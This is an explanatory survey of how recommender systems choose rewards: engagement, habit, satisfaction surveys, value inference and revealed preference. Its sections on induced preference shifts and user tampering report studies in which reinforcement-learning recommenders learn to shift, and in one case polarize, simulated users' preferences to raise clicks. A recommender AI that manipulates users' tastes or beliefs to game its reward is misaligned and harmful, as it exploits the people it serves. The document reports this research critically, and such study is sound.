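Habit is a more serious problem. When the two pulls faded at the same speed in the simulations, the method made large errors about which items the user found useful. The result could be worse if a habit lasts longer than the benefit of a useful item. The method identifies utility only as the pull that fades more slowly, so it would label the habit as utility and recommend more of the items that reinforce it. The habit-forming item in the earlier example would then come first again. Agarwal and colleagues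 say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, but they expect returns to be a better guide than engagement on average, citing research that links utility to long-term retention.

Rewarding long-term use can also lead a system to encourage less use in the short term. In *Learning to Take a Break*, Saig and Rosenfeld note that pushing people to consume more can burn them out and make them leave, and propose learning when to suggest a break to each user. A long-term reward benefits users when overuse drives them away, but not when overuse becomes a habit that keeps them coming back.

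### When changing the user pays

A policy that maximizes clicks on the current visit takes the user's tastes as given, but one with a longer horizon can also gain by changing them if the new tastes are easier to satisfy. They may be easier to satisfy because the platform has more content of that kind, or because people with strong tastes click more reliably than people with mild ones. Nobody has to program this behaviour in, because training favours any sequence of recommendations that raises the total reward.

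Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The users' preferences drifted partly towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, which let a recommender get more engagement from them.

The researchers trained a short-sighted policy and a long-horizon one. They then estimated how much users would have valued the items they chose under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. They also trained another long-horizon policy whose reward included both estimates.

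| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, penalized for shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but it did so by recommending items that would have had no value to the same users at the start. Even the short-sighted policy shifted users' preferences, though less. The penalty reversed the long-horizon policy's shift but reduced its engagement by 30%.

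The penalized policy was bound to do well on these measures because they were part of its reward. The measures also count any departure from the two baselines as a loss, even a change the user welcomes, such as a new taste for opera. Carroll and colleagues accept this as a cautious default. They also say they chose the set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, so the results show that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

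Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define user tampering in causal terms. A recommendation can affect a user's opinions, which affect later clicks and therefore the reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can change opinions in a way that raises its expected reward. A policy "exploits" tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different choice from the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This second definition covers both welcome and harmful changes.

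Their simulation has five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three sources of political posts. The system makes 30 recommendations to a user and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other post. Each post from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

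Showing this user 30 left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks if nothing changed. If instead eight right-wing posts were enough to reach the limit, the system would get 0.8 clicks from those eight and 16.5 from the next 22, or 17.3 in all.

The learned policy followed this pattern with left-wing users, first showing centrist and left-wing posts to identify the user's leaning, then mostly right-wing posts, and then left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed the centrist user the kind of posts they already liked. It used the same strategy on users it had not been trained on.

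The result depends on the assumption that opposing posts polarize people. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this assumption on studies of social media but call their version greatly simplified. Their simulated users view all 30 recommendations, whereas a real person might leave after several posts they dislike. A much simpler policy, which chose at random for the first ten recommendations and then kept recommending the most-clicked source, earned similar rewards. A system could therefore earn a high reward without polarizing users, although the learning algorithm learned to polarize them each time the researchers retrained it.

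Users who react to a feed by consuming less of it can limit how far it changes their opinions. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) compares simulated users who keep consuming whatever the platform offers with users who cut back. The passive users earned the platform the most, and their opinions drifted the most. The opinions of users who cut back returned to where they started.

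### Evidence from deployed systems

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a large short-video platform, which ran a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for several weeks after the campaign ended. It is hard to tell whether the users' tastes had changed or they had discovered tastes they already had.

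Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that these users would like them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the system kept recommending similar videos afterwards. On this account, the system's estimates improved while the users' tastes stayed the same. The researchers support this with changes in what the feed showed and differences between users who had seen more or less celebrity content before. But the campaign could also have raised viewing for weeks by giving people a new taste for celebrity videos. Either way, a reward based on use would count the campaign as a success, although its purpose was to get people to sleep.

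Observations from TikTok don't fit the simulations in which everyone's preferences converge on the same point. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) analysed donated viewing histories and found that people like change and that a user's interests never converge. This makes a complete collapse of tastes less plausible, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how TikTok changed users' interests.

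Of these deployed systems, Pinterest's use-case adoption reward comes closest to deliberately widening what users engage with. In its A/B test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more use cases rose by 0.18%. The feed may have uncovered dormant interests or created new ones. To tell which happened, Pinterest would have to show both groups the same neutral selection of Pins after the test and compare what they chose.

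## Satisfaction as users report it

Clicks, replies and return visits can all rise because of a habit that users regret, so a platform can also ask users whether they are glad of what they watched. Satisfaction is a user's own judgement that an item or a visit was worthwhile, but platforms and researchers measure it with survey questions about quite different things.

Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" while the video is still on screen, so the answers mostly reflect enjoyment at that moment. Facebook has asked users how well a video matches their interests and whether a post was worth their time. The question about time requires users to judge the whole experience. Researchers have also asked people about their values, such as tradition or tolerance, and ranked feeds to reflect them.

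Users can give the same item different ratings depending on what a survey asks. A tutorial on fixing a tap may be dull to watch but worth the time if the repair works. A football clip can match a fan's interests without being worth their time, and someone who values tolerance may enjoy a post that mocks strangers. Timing also matters, because a viewer surveyed straight after the tutorial has not yet tried to fix the tap.

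### From a few answers to a ranking score

To turn users' answers into a reward, a platform surveys some users, corrects for who responds, trains a model to predict everyone's answers, and adds the prediction to the ranking score.

Kuaishou surveys users about a video only after they have watched seven seconds or half of it, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. This ensures that respondents have seen what they are judging, but it leaves out users who swipe away after two seconds, who may be the least satisfied.

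Fewer than one view in 10,000 on Kuaishou produces an answer. A billion views could still produce close to 100,000 answers, which is enough to learn about users in general. But someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer less than once every 100 days, so predictions for that person depend mainly on other people's answers.

Users who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. *USM* (2024) describes a survey system for recommendations that corrects for this with a second model, which predicts the probability that a user will submit an answer. The system weights each answer by the inverse of that probability, the same correction engineers use for clicks on items that few users notice. One of the second model's most important inputs is how many surveys the user has submitted before.

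Suppose 10,000 people watch the sensational clip from the running example, and 30% of them find it worth their time. Fans of the channel like the clip more and answer surveys more often:

| Viewers | Number | Share satisfied | Share who answer | Answers | Satisfied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 2,000 | 70% | 10% | 200 | 140 |
| Others | 8,000 | 20% | 2.5% | 200 | 40 |

In the raw answers, 180 out of 400 people are satisfied, or 45%. After weighting, each fan's answer counts as 10 people and each other answer as 40. The estimate becomes (1,400 + 1,600) ÷ 10,000, which is the correct 30%.

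The correction works here because satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to answer. If satisfied people among the others answered twice as often, at 5%, the weighted estimate would be about 41%. The model can't detect this from the answers, because it has no data on how satisfied the users who didn't answer were.

There is some evidence that dissatisfied users are less likely to leave ratings. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) trained a model to infer ratings from sessions on a customer chat service. Most of the customers who had left no rating were probably dissatisfied, unlike those who had left one. A video app has no conversations to analyse, so it would have to infer the missing responses from users' behaviour.

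The wording of a survey question can also make answers overly positive. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Several participants said it was hard to get any answer except 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Asking whether a video was "worth your time" sets a low standard, so the answers don't separate good videos from very good ones. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

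Once a platform has corrected answers, it trains a model to predict them from data it has for every user and video. In an interview published as *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop paper, says this is the same technology as predicting a click. The platform can then add the prediction to the weighted sum.

Kuaishou gives users' questionnaire answers their own small set of parameters, so that the far more numerous clicks and watches don't outweigh them. It then trains the main ranking model to place videos that users called satisfying above those they didn't. In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

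### Counting satisfied views

A platform that can predict satisfaction still has to decide what to count. Here are three possible rewards per impression for the running example. The first counts the views that people call worth their time, the measure used earlier to discount clickbait. The second subtracts from that count the views that people say weren't worth their time. The third counts the minutes watched by satisfied viewers, assuming they watch for as long as everyone else.

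| Video | Satisfied views | Satisfied minus unsatisfied views | Satisfied minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sensational clip | 0.090 | −0.120 | 0.09 |
| B: tutorial | 0.096 | 0.072 | 0.58 |
| C: friend's video | 0.140 | 0.080 | 0.28 |

The clip comes last in every column, although it gets the most clicks. The friend's video ranks first when the reward is satisfied views, because more people click on it, and the tutorial ranks first when the reward is minutes. If a regretted view counted at least about 1.22 times as much as a satisfying one, the tutorial would also overtake the friend's video in the second column.

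YouTube uses a satisfaction reward it calls "valued watchtime". It asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and only videos rated four or five count. A model predicts the ratings of people who weren't asked, and YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions. According to Search Engine Journal, Todd Beaupré of YouTube says the aim is to understand how viewers feel about the time they spend, as well as what they do.

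YouTube doesn't treat satisfaction as a sufficient reason to recommend a video. It gives the example of videos claiming that the Earth is flat, which it doesn't want to recommend even though some viewers are very satisfied with them. For news and information, it also uses ratings from human evaluators, which can overrule the survey predictions.

### Asking users whether they will return

Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta tested asking users, right after a video recommendation, how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They call the answer Retentive Relevance. They asked other users one of two established questions: "Was this video worth your time?" or "To what extent does this video match your interests?"

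The surveys ran in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They appeared at random, even after videos that users had skipped. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences between people who responded and people who didn't, including age, region, activity and time on the platform.

They then trained models to predict whether each user would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. The baseline model used the user's past and same-day activity, their response to the video, its content and some demographic data. The other models added the answer to one survey question.

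| Answer added to the model | Number of answers | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Likely to return for more posts like this | 63,708 | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Matches your interests | 58,872 | 0.838 | 0.635 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random user who returned than to a random user who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The return question reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 17% to 14%. It helped most for users with little activity, whose behaviour gives the model less information.

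Neither of the other questions made a significant difference. But different people answered each question, and the paper gives only one baseline, so differences between the samples may explain part of the gap.

Meta then trained a model to predict the return answer for any user and video. If *p* is the predicted probability of a positive answer, the ranking score changes as follows:

- if *p* is above 0.76, it rises by a fixed amount α;
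- if *p* is below 0.38, it falls by β × (0.38 − *p*);
- otherwise it stays the same.

Meta set the thresholds so that about 80% of the predictions that trigger a boost are right, but only about 60% of those that trigger a demotion. The demotion therefore starts at zero and grows as *p* falls. In a 14-day A/B test, the new ranking had these effects:

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
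| Sessions per user | +0.030 | 0.004 to 0.056 |
| How often users liked a video | +0.169 | 0.069 to 0.269 |
| How often users skipped a video | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
| Communication between users | +0.052 | 0.013 to 0.091 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |
| All negative feedback | −1.527 | −1.622 to −1.432 |
| Content that users reported | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |
| Reports relative to likes | −0.825 | −0.900 to −0.750 |

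The paper labels these changes as percentages in the table's heading but as percentage points in its caption. Percentages make more sense for sessions per user, which is a count. They are also more plausible for "not interested", since a fall of 2.6 percentage points would require a starting rate of at least 2.6%. If the figures are percentages, the increase in sessions would amount to about one extra visit a year for someone who opened the app ten times a day.

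It isn't clear that a question chosen because it predicts return still measures satisfaction. A person can regret spending an evening watching clips and correctly predict doing the same tomorrow. "Are you hooked on videos like this?" might do even better on the test that Bakhshi and colleagues use. The "worth your time" question is closer to what users would mean by satisfaction, but it failed that test.

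But the two questions overlap. When the researchers compared average answers within types of content, the return question correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with matching interests. Complaints also fell in the live test, which is hard to explain if the new ranking only reinforced a habit. The return question probably measures both satisfaction and expected habit. The researchers didn't report whether more users in the experiment called the videos worth their time.

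### Satisfaction predicted from engagement

Both of Meta's survey models take predictions of engagement as inputs, so one could object that a platform that distrusts engagement has reintroduced it under another name.

The objection has some merit. Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers to the return question shared little information with any single engagement signal, which is a good reason to ask the question. But the model predicts the answers from engagement predictions, content data and past behaviour, so it can't recover any part of an answer that is unrelated to these inputs.

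The survey model can, however, use the same inputs differently. The ordinary score adds up the predictions with fixed weights, whereas the survey model learns its weights from users' survey ratings. It might learn, for example, that people tend to give poor ratings to videos with a high predicted click rate and a low predicted chance of being finished.

Meta has evidence that this helps on Facebook Reels. When its earlier rule of thumb labelled a video as matching a user's interests, users agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the survey model. In the live test, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. These ratings were new answers from users, so the improvement wasn't just in the model's predictions, although the survey used the same kind of question that the model had been trained on.

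Predictions for individual videos remain rough. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' real answers. If predictions and answers were jointly normal, the video with the higher prediction of any two would get the better answer only about 56% of the time. A feed that makes thousands of such choices could still improve on average.

### Inferring value from "See less often"

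Another approach uses a rare but clear signal from users to interpret all their other behaviour. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) applies it to Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. The paper treats value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and estimates the probability that a user valued a notification, given everything the user did with it.

Their clear signal, or anchor, was the "See less often" button. They assumed that nobody who valued a notification would press it. A simplified version shows how this helps. Let *s* be the share of people who press the button among those who don't value the notification. If pressing depends only on value, then for people who showed some behaviour *b*,

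P(press | *b*) = P(not valued | *b*) × *s*

and therefore

P(valued | *b*) = 1 − P(press | *b*) / *s*

Suppose *s* is 2%. If 0.2% of people who reply to the tweet press the button, the probability that a replier valued the notification is 1 − 0.2/2, or 90%. If 1.4% of people who click press it, the probability that someone who clicked valued the notification is 30%. The researchers assumed a starting probability of 50%, so a click would count as evidence that the person did not value the notification.

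A similar problem arose in the Twitter data, where people often opened a notification to see what it was before pressing "See less often". This made opening a notification look like a bad sign. Milli and colleagues fixed this by letting the chance of pressing "See less often" depend on whether the user had opened the notification. In the simplified example, if *s* is 4% among people who click, the estimate for a click becomes 1 − 1.4/4, or 65%.

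| Behaviour | Probability of value before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Following a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |

This method replaces hand-picked weights with estimates from data, and it can account for combinations of actions that a weighted sum can't. For example, a long stay in the app was stronger evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there than if the user was already in the app.

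The estimates still depend on assumptions about value. To fit the model, the researchers assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. The high figure for replies also depends on angry repliers pressing the button. If they don't, the model counts their replies as signs of value.

Milli and colleagues checked that the results fitted their expectations, for example that a retweet is better evidence than a click. They suggested comparing the estimates with survey answers but didn't do so.

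### More activity without more satisfaction

Users of the film site MovieLens rate many films as well as clicking on them, which allows a direct comparison of ratings and clicks. In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 1,508 volunteers to six recommendation algorithms and followed each volunteer for a month.

One algorithm ranked films by predicted star rating. Another ranked them by the predicted chance of a positive action, which meant giving a high rating, opening a film's page or adding it to a wishlist. Three were bandits that combined these predictions, two of them with the film's age and popularity as well. The sixth used reinforcement learning to reward recommendations when the user came back within a week. Here are the results for four of them:

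| Measure | Predicted rating | Predicted action | Simplest combination | Return within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front pages viewed per user | 9.6 | 13.1 | 14.1 | 10.5 |
| Further pages of recommendations viewed | 41.8 | 72.6 | 48.4 | 35.2 |
| Front pages with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Front pages with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| Average satisfaction answer | 2.89 | 3.03 | 3.00 | 2.62 |

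Ranking by predicted action doubled the rate of positive actions on the front page. It also raised the rate of negative actions, such as low ratings and clicks on "not interested", to more than two and a half times its previous level. Users looked through far more pages of recommendations, and those who browsed more tended to be less satisfied. They may have browsed more because they couldn't find a film they wanted.

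A team judging by page views would have chosen the action-based algorithm, but its users were not significantly more or less satisfied. The study could easily have missed a difference because it collected only about 60 answers per question for each algorithm. If the answers had a standard deviation of 1, a difference would need to be about 0.37 to reach two standard errors.

The algorithm that rewarded return visits had the lowest average satisfaction, though this difference wasn't significant either. It also didn't bring users back more often. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its simple linear model may have been too weak for the task, so the result is only weak evidence about better systems with the same reward.

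### What platform staff agreed on

Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop held to establish what platforms had already learned about signals other than engagement. Participants discussed a list of propositions for eight hours, and the paper gives the public evidence for each. Much of that evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents.

| Proposition | Main public evidence | Strength of evidence |
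|---|---|---|
| Ranking by predicted engagement raises time spent and retention | Partly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram | Strong for time spent, weaker for retention |
| The weights that maximize retention are hard to find | Experiments can test few combinations, and observational data are biased | Moderate |
| Longer and more effortful actions matter more for retention | YouTube's account of its switch to watch time | Weak |
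| Giving weight to quality often raises long-term retention | Facebook users without most quality terms were more active after a month but less active after two years | Fairly strong |
| Quality and engagement often conflict | Many studies and internal analyses, with some exceptions | Moderate |
| Posts that engage a diverse audience tend to be better | A Facebook study of comments and Twitter's Community Notes | Moderate |
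| Models can predict survey answers about items | YouTube, Facebook and Instagram describe using such models | Strong on use, limited on accuracy |
| Wording changes the answers | Participants' experience and general survey research | Moderate |
| Survey answers tend to track quality | Using "worth your time" predictions for political posts cut views of misinformation by 12% in a Facebook test | Moderate |
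| Using survey answers in ranking helps retention | None that was clear in 2024 | Weak |
| Ranking changes affect the experiences users report | Instagram changes reduced the reported severity of bullying, though not how common it was | Moderate |
| Ranking changes rarely move overall satisfaction measurably | Several large Facebook tests with tiny or no effects | Strong for Facebook |
| Effects on well-being or polarization are usually below 0.05 standard deviations | Large experiments lasting up to six months | Strong for short-term effects on individuals |
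| Some groups experience much larger effects | Participants disagreed about how common this is | Weak |
| Few people use ranking controls | Only 0.72% of people hid like counts when Meta made this optional | Strong |
| Negative controls track quality and survey answers | A Facebook model of dislikes raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% | Moderate |
| The effect of transparency on retention is unknown | Very few tests | Little evidence either way |
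| Generative AI could rate quality and give users new controls | Discussion only | Speculative |

The evidence on survey answers and retention has improved since 2024. The tests at Facebook Reels, at Kuaishou and on Meta's feed with the return question all found small gains in retention. The companies were testing their own systems and used different questions, so the results don't show that every satisfaction survey would have the same effect.

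The finding about overall satisfaction helps explain why companies put surveys about single videos into the ranking score but judge new versions by retention. An A/B test would need about 80,000 answers in each group to detect a change of 0.01 standard deviations in overall satisfaction. If 2% of users answered, the company would have to survey 4 million people per group.

### Asking about values instead of videos

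An answer given right after a video may also reflect a passing mood. A tired viewer might rate anything soothing as satisfying. If moods vary independently of what people watch, they add noise that averages out over many answers. But if people watch certain videos mainly when they are tired or lonely, a model will attribute some of the mood's effect to those videos.

Kuaishou's researchers see an advantage in asking users immediately, because the answer captures the experience before memory alters it. Some platforms instead ask about a whole session when the user next opens the app, which gives regret time to develop but makes it harder to tell which video caused it. Theories of inconsistent preferences address which of these judgements should count.

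A platform could also ask about something more stable. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users rank posts by 19 basic values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure. A language model, GPT-4o, scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight *wⱼ* between −1 and 1, and the ranking score is

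score = Σ*ⱼ* *wⱼ* × *vⱼ*

where *vⱼ* is the post's score for value *j*. A post that strongly expresses caring scores 6 for someone who gives caring a weight of 1, and −6 for someone who gives it −1. This is a weighted sum like the one behind an engagement feed, but users choose the weights and the terms describe posts instead of predicted actions.

The researchers tested whether people could recognize a feed ranked by their values, using posts from their own X feeds. In the first study, 141 people saw two unlabelled feeds side by side. One was ranked by a value the person had rated highly in a questionnaire, and the other kept X's order. Participants picked the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate varied widely by value. For example, it was 89.7% for feeds ranked by caring and 47.1% for those ranked by avoiding upsetting other people.

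In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. A feed that compromises between several values may be harder to recognize, even if it fits the person better.

The researchers also compared the two orders for the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of posts that appear in the same order in both feeds minus the share in the opposite order. The average was 0.06, which means the two feeds put about 53% of pairs in the same order.

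Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But a tau near zero shows only that the two orders are nearly unrelated, and sorting posts alphabetically would probably give a similar figure. The studies asked people to recognize a feed, but didn't ask whether they preferred it or found it worth their time. Audits that ask users which posts they want to see test this more directly.

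## Does engagement reveal what users want?

Platforms get far more clicks than survey answers, so their rankings still depend mostly on what people do. The usual justification is an idea from economics called revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. Applied to a recommender system, the argument has four premises:

1. When users engage with an item, they are choosing that item over the alternatives.
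2. People's choices show what they prefer.
3. People are better off when they get what they prefer.
4. Adding up predicted engagement ranks items, and whole policies, in the order users would prefer.

If all four are true, a system that maximizes engagement also does the best it can for its users. If any of them is false, engagement can rise while users become worse off. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) points out that a recommender system predicts clicks, while its designers hope to identify preferences.

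### The case for engagement

Engaging with an item takes time that the user could have spent on something else, whereas answering a survey commits the user to nothing. Users also know things about themselves that a platform doesn't, such as how tired they are or whether they have already fixed the tap they looked up how to repair.

The best evidence comes from online shops, where economists can estimate consumer surplus, the difference between the most a shopper would pay for a product and its price. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Morozov, Donnelly and Kanodia (2023) analysed a large randomized experiment that compared personalized rankings with a bestseller list. Shoppers who saw personalized rankings searched and bought more. The researchers used a model of how people search to infer what the retailer's algorithm was maximizing and how much shoppers gained. The algorithm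 gave some weight to profit, but personalization still raised consumer surplus substantially. The researchers argue that retailers may have good reason to serve shoppers well, since this keeps them as customers. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) note in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that some shoppers gained more than others.

A field experiment in *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) measured one benefit of recommendations, the money shoppers saved. For each recommended product page they viewed, shoppers viewed 0.63 fewer category pages and 0.14 fewer search pages. The recommendations created a surplus of $56,631, or 3.8% of sales. The retailer received two-thirds of it as extra revenue, and shoppers saved the rest, about $19,000, through lower prices.

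Estimates of consumer surplus can't establish the whole argument, because they rely on the assumption that choices show preferences. Morozov and colleagues infer what products are worth to shoppers from their searches and purchases, so a shop that tempted people into purchases they later regretted would also appear to create surplus. Estimates of price savings depend less on this assumption, although a discount doesn't help someone who never needed the product.

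### Clicking to train the feed

The first premise can fail because users know that their clicks affect what they see next. Suppose someone would get 1 unit of enjoyment from a cat video, but expects that watching it will make each of the next ten recommendations worse by 0.2 units. They would lose 2 units to gain 1, so they skip the video. The log records this as a rejection, even though they would have enjoyed the video.

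In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for this behaviour with 750 people and a music player they had built. They told half the participants to expect personalized recommendations at the end. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of how the algorithm learned their tastes. The researchers controlled which songs people heard, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the recommendations.

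Participants who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as participants who read that it mainly used listening time. Some may have just been following a hint. But people who expected recommendations also behaved differently on almost every measure from people who didn't, which suggests that many were trying to improve the recommendations they would get.

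In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did this on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked so that they wouldn't hear too many similar ones, and others kept separate accounts for different moods. Users also try to change other people's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 people, and 32 said they had engaged with content, or avoided it, to do this. Some users want to boost creators they believe the platform is suppressing.

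A strategic click can still be informative. If someone presses "like" on a song to hear more of the same, that is useful to the system, perhaps more so than an absent-minded like. The bigger problem, as Cen and colleagues point out, is that behaviour under one algorithm may not predict behaviour under another. If people press "like" because they think likes affect their recommendations, the old data will mislead a platform that switches to ranking by viewing time.

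### Chips and salad

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that platforms make the mistake of assuming users want more of something because they keep consuming it, and that they would do so even if they cared only about users' happiness. For example, a host might refill a bowl of chips because you finished it. You finish the refill too, then go home wishing you had eaten less. The host's assumption that you wanted more would probably have been right if the bowl had held salad.

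Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user views items one after another, and four numbers determine what happens:

- *v* is the value of an average item to the reflective self, while that self is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could gain elsewhere in the time it takes to view one item.
- *q* is the content's span, the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
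- *p* is its moreishness, the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. The user would then like to leave, but stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps finding items appealing. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs the user *W* in lost time. The expected totals are therefore

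items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self anticipates all this and avoids the platform if the net benefit would be negative. With *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, moreishness has these effects:

| Moreishness *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
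| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Engagement peaks at 15 items, where a visit is worth nothing to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the peak always falls at this point of zero value when the platform can change only moreishness. If the platform kept raising moreishness, engagement would climb steadily and then collapse as its heaviest users quit.

Sessions can also get longer because the content is better. With no moreishness and a span of 14/15, users would again view 15 items, but their net benefit would be 7.5. The platform can't use session length to distinguish the two cases.

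Raising moreishness can help users if more gripping content is also more valuable. If value rose with moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + *p*, the user would benefit most at a moreishness of about 0.68, viewing 12 items for a net benefit of 9.7. Up to that point, raising engagement would help the user, but engagement would keep rising until moreishness reached about 0.93, where the user would view 24 items and again gain nothing.

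### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value per item.

Padding gives content a longer span but a lower value, and it can harm users even if they have no impulsive self. Suppose a concise tutorial series has a value of 3 per video and a span of 0.5. With *W* at 1, users watch two videos on average and gain 4. If a padded series has a value of 1.3 and a span of 0.9, they watch ten on average but gain only 3. Ranking by engagement would favour the padded series.

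A second theorem gives conditions under which maximizing engagement is nearly as good as maximizing benefit. Suppose no content has a moreishness above α, and the average value of every kind of content is within β of some number *v₀*. Then the user loses at most

2β × *T* + α(*v₀* + β)/(1 − α)

where *T* is the number of items the user would view if the platform chose the best content for them. With *T* = 10, *v₀* = 1.5, α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.28, out of a net benefit of about 5. If β is 0.1, the limit rises to about 2.1.

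These conditions are hard to meet. If all content were worth about the same, a recommender's choices would matter little. But engagement can also be a good guide when content varies widely in value, as long as better content holds people's interest longer and none of it is moreish. For example, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the calculus tutorial with the most views might be the best one.

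### Temptation

The two-selves model explains why people stay too long. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model why they pick the wrong item. Each item has an enrichment *u*, which is what the user really gains from it, and a temptation *t*, which is its appeal in the moment. The user picks the option with the highest

choice score = λ*u* + (1 − λ)*t*

where λ is the weight the user gives to enrichment. The options always include something outside the platform. Here is a hypothetical user with λ at 0.25:

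| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Sensational clip | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Gambling site, outside the platform | 1 | 5 | 4 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, its most enriching item, the user goes gambling and gains 1. If it recommends only the science show, the user watches it and gains 5. If it then adds the clip, the user picks that instead and gains only 2. If people always chose what was best for them, an extra option could never reduce their gain.

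Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend whichever item gives the highest expected enrichment on that visit, allowing for what the user will do if they turn it down. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option the user has at that moment. In simulations where users behaved as the model assumed, the policy beat ranking by clicks, by ratings and by enrichment alone, even when it used estimated values. A further test used real film ratings from MovieLens, but the researchers had to reconstruct the clicks and assumed that temptation did not affect ratings. The results show that the policy would help people who choose as the model assumes, but they don't establish that real people choose that way.

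*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) presents evidence that many people have trouble resisting social media. The 2020 randomized experiment included roughly 2,000 American adults, according to Brookings' *Digital addiction*. Temporary incentives to use social media less had lasting effects, which suggests that it is habit-forming. Letting people set limits on their own future screen time also reduced their use substantially. People who never used their phones more than they wanted would gain nothing from such a limit.

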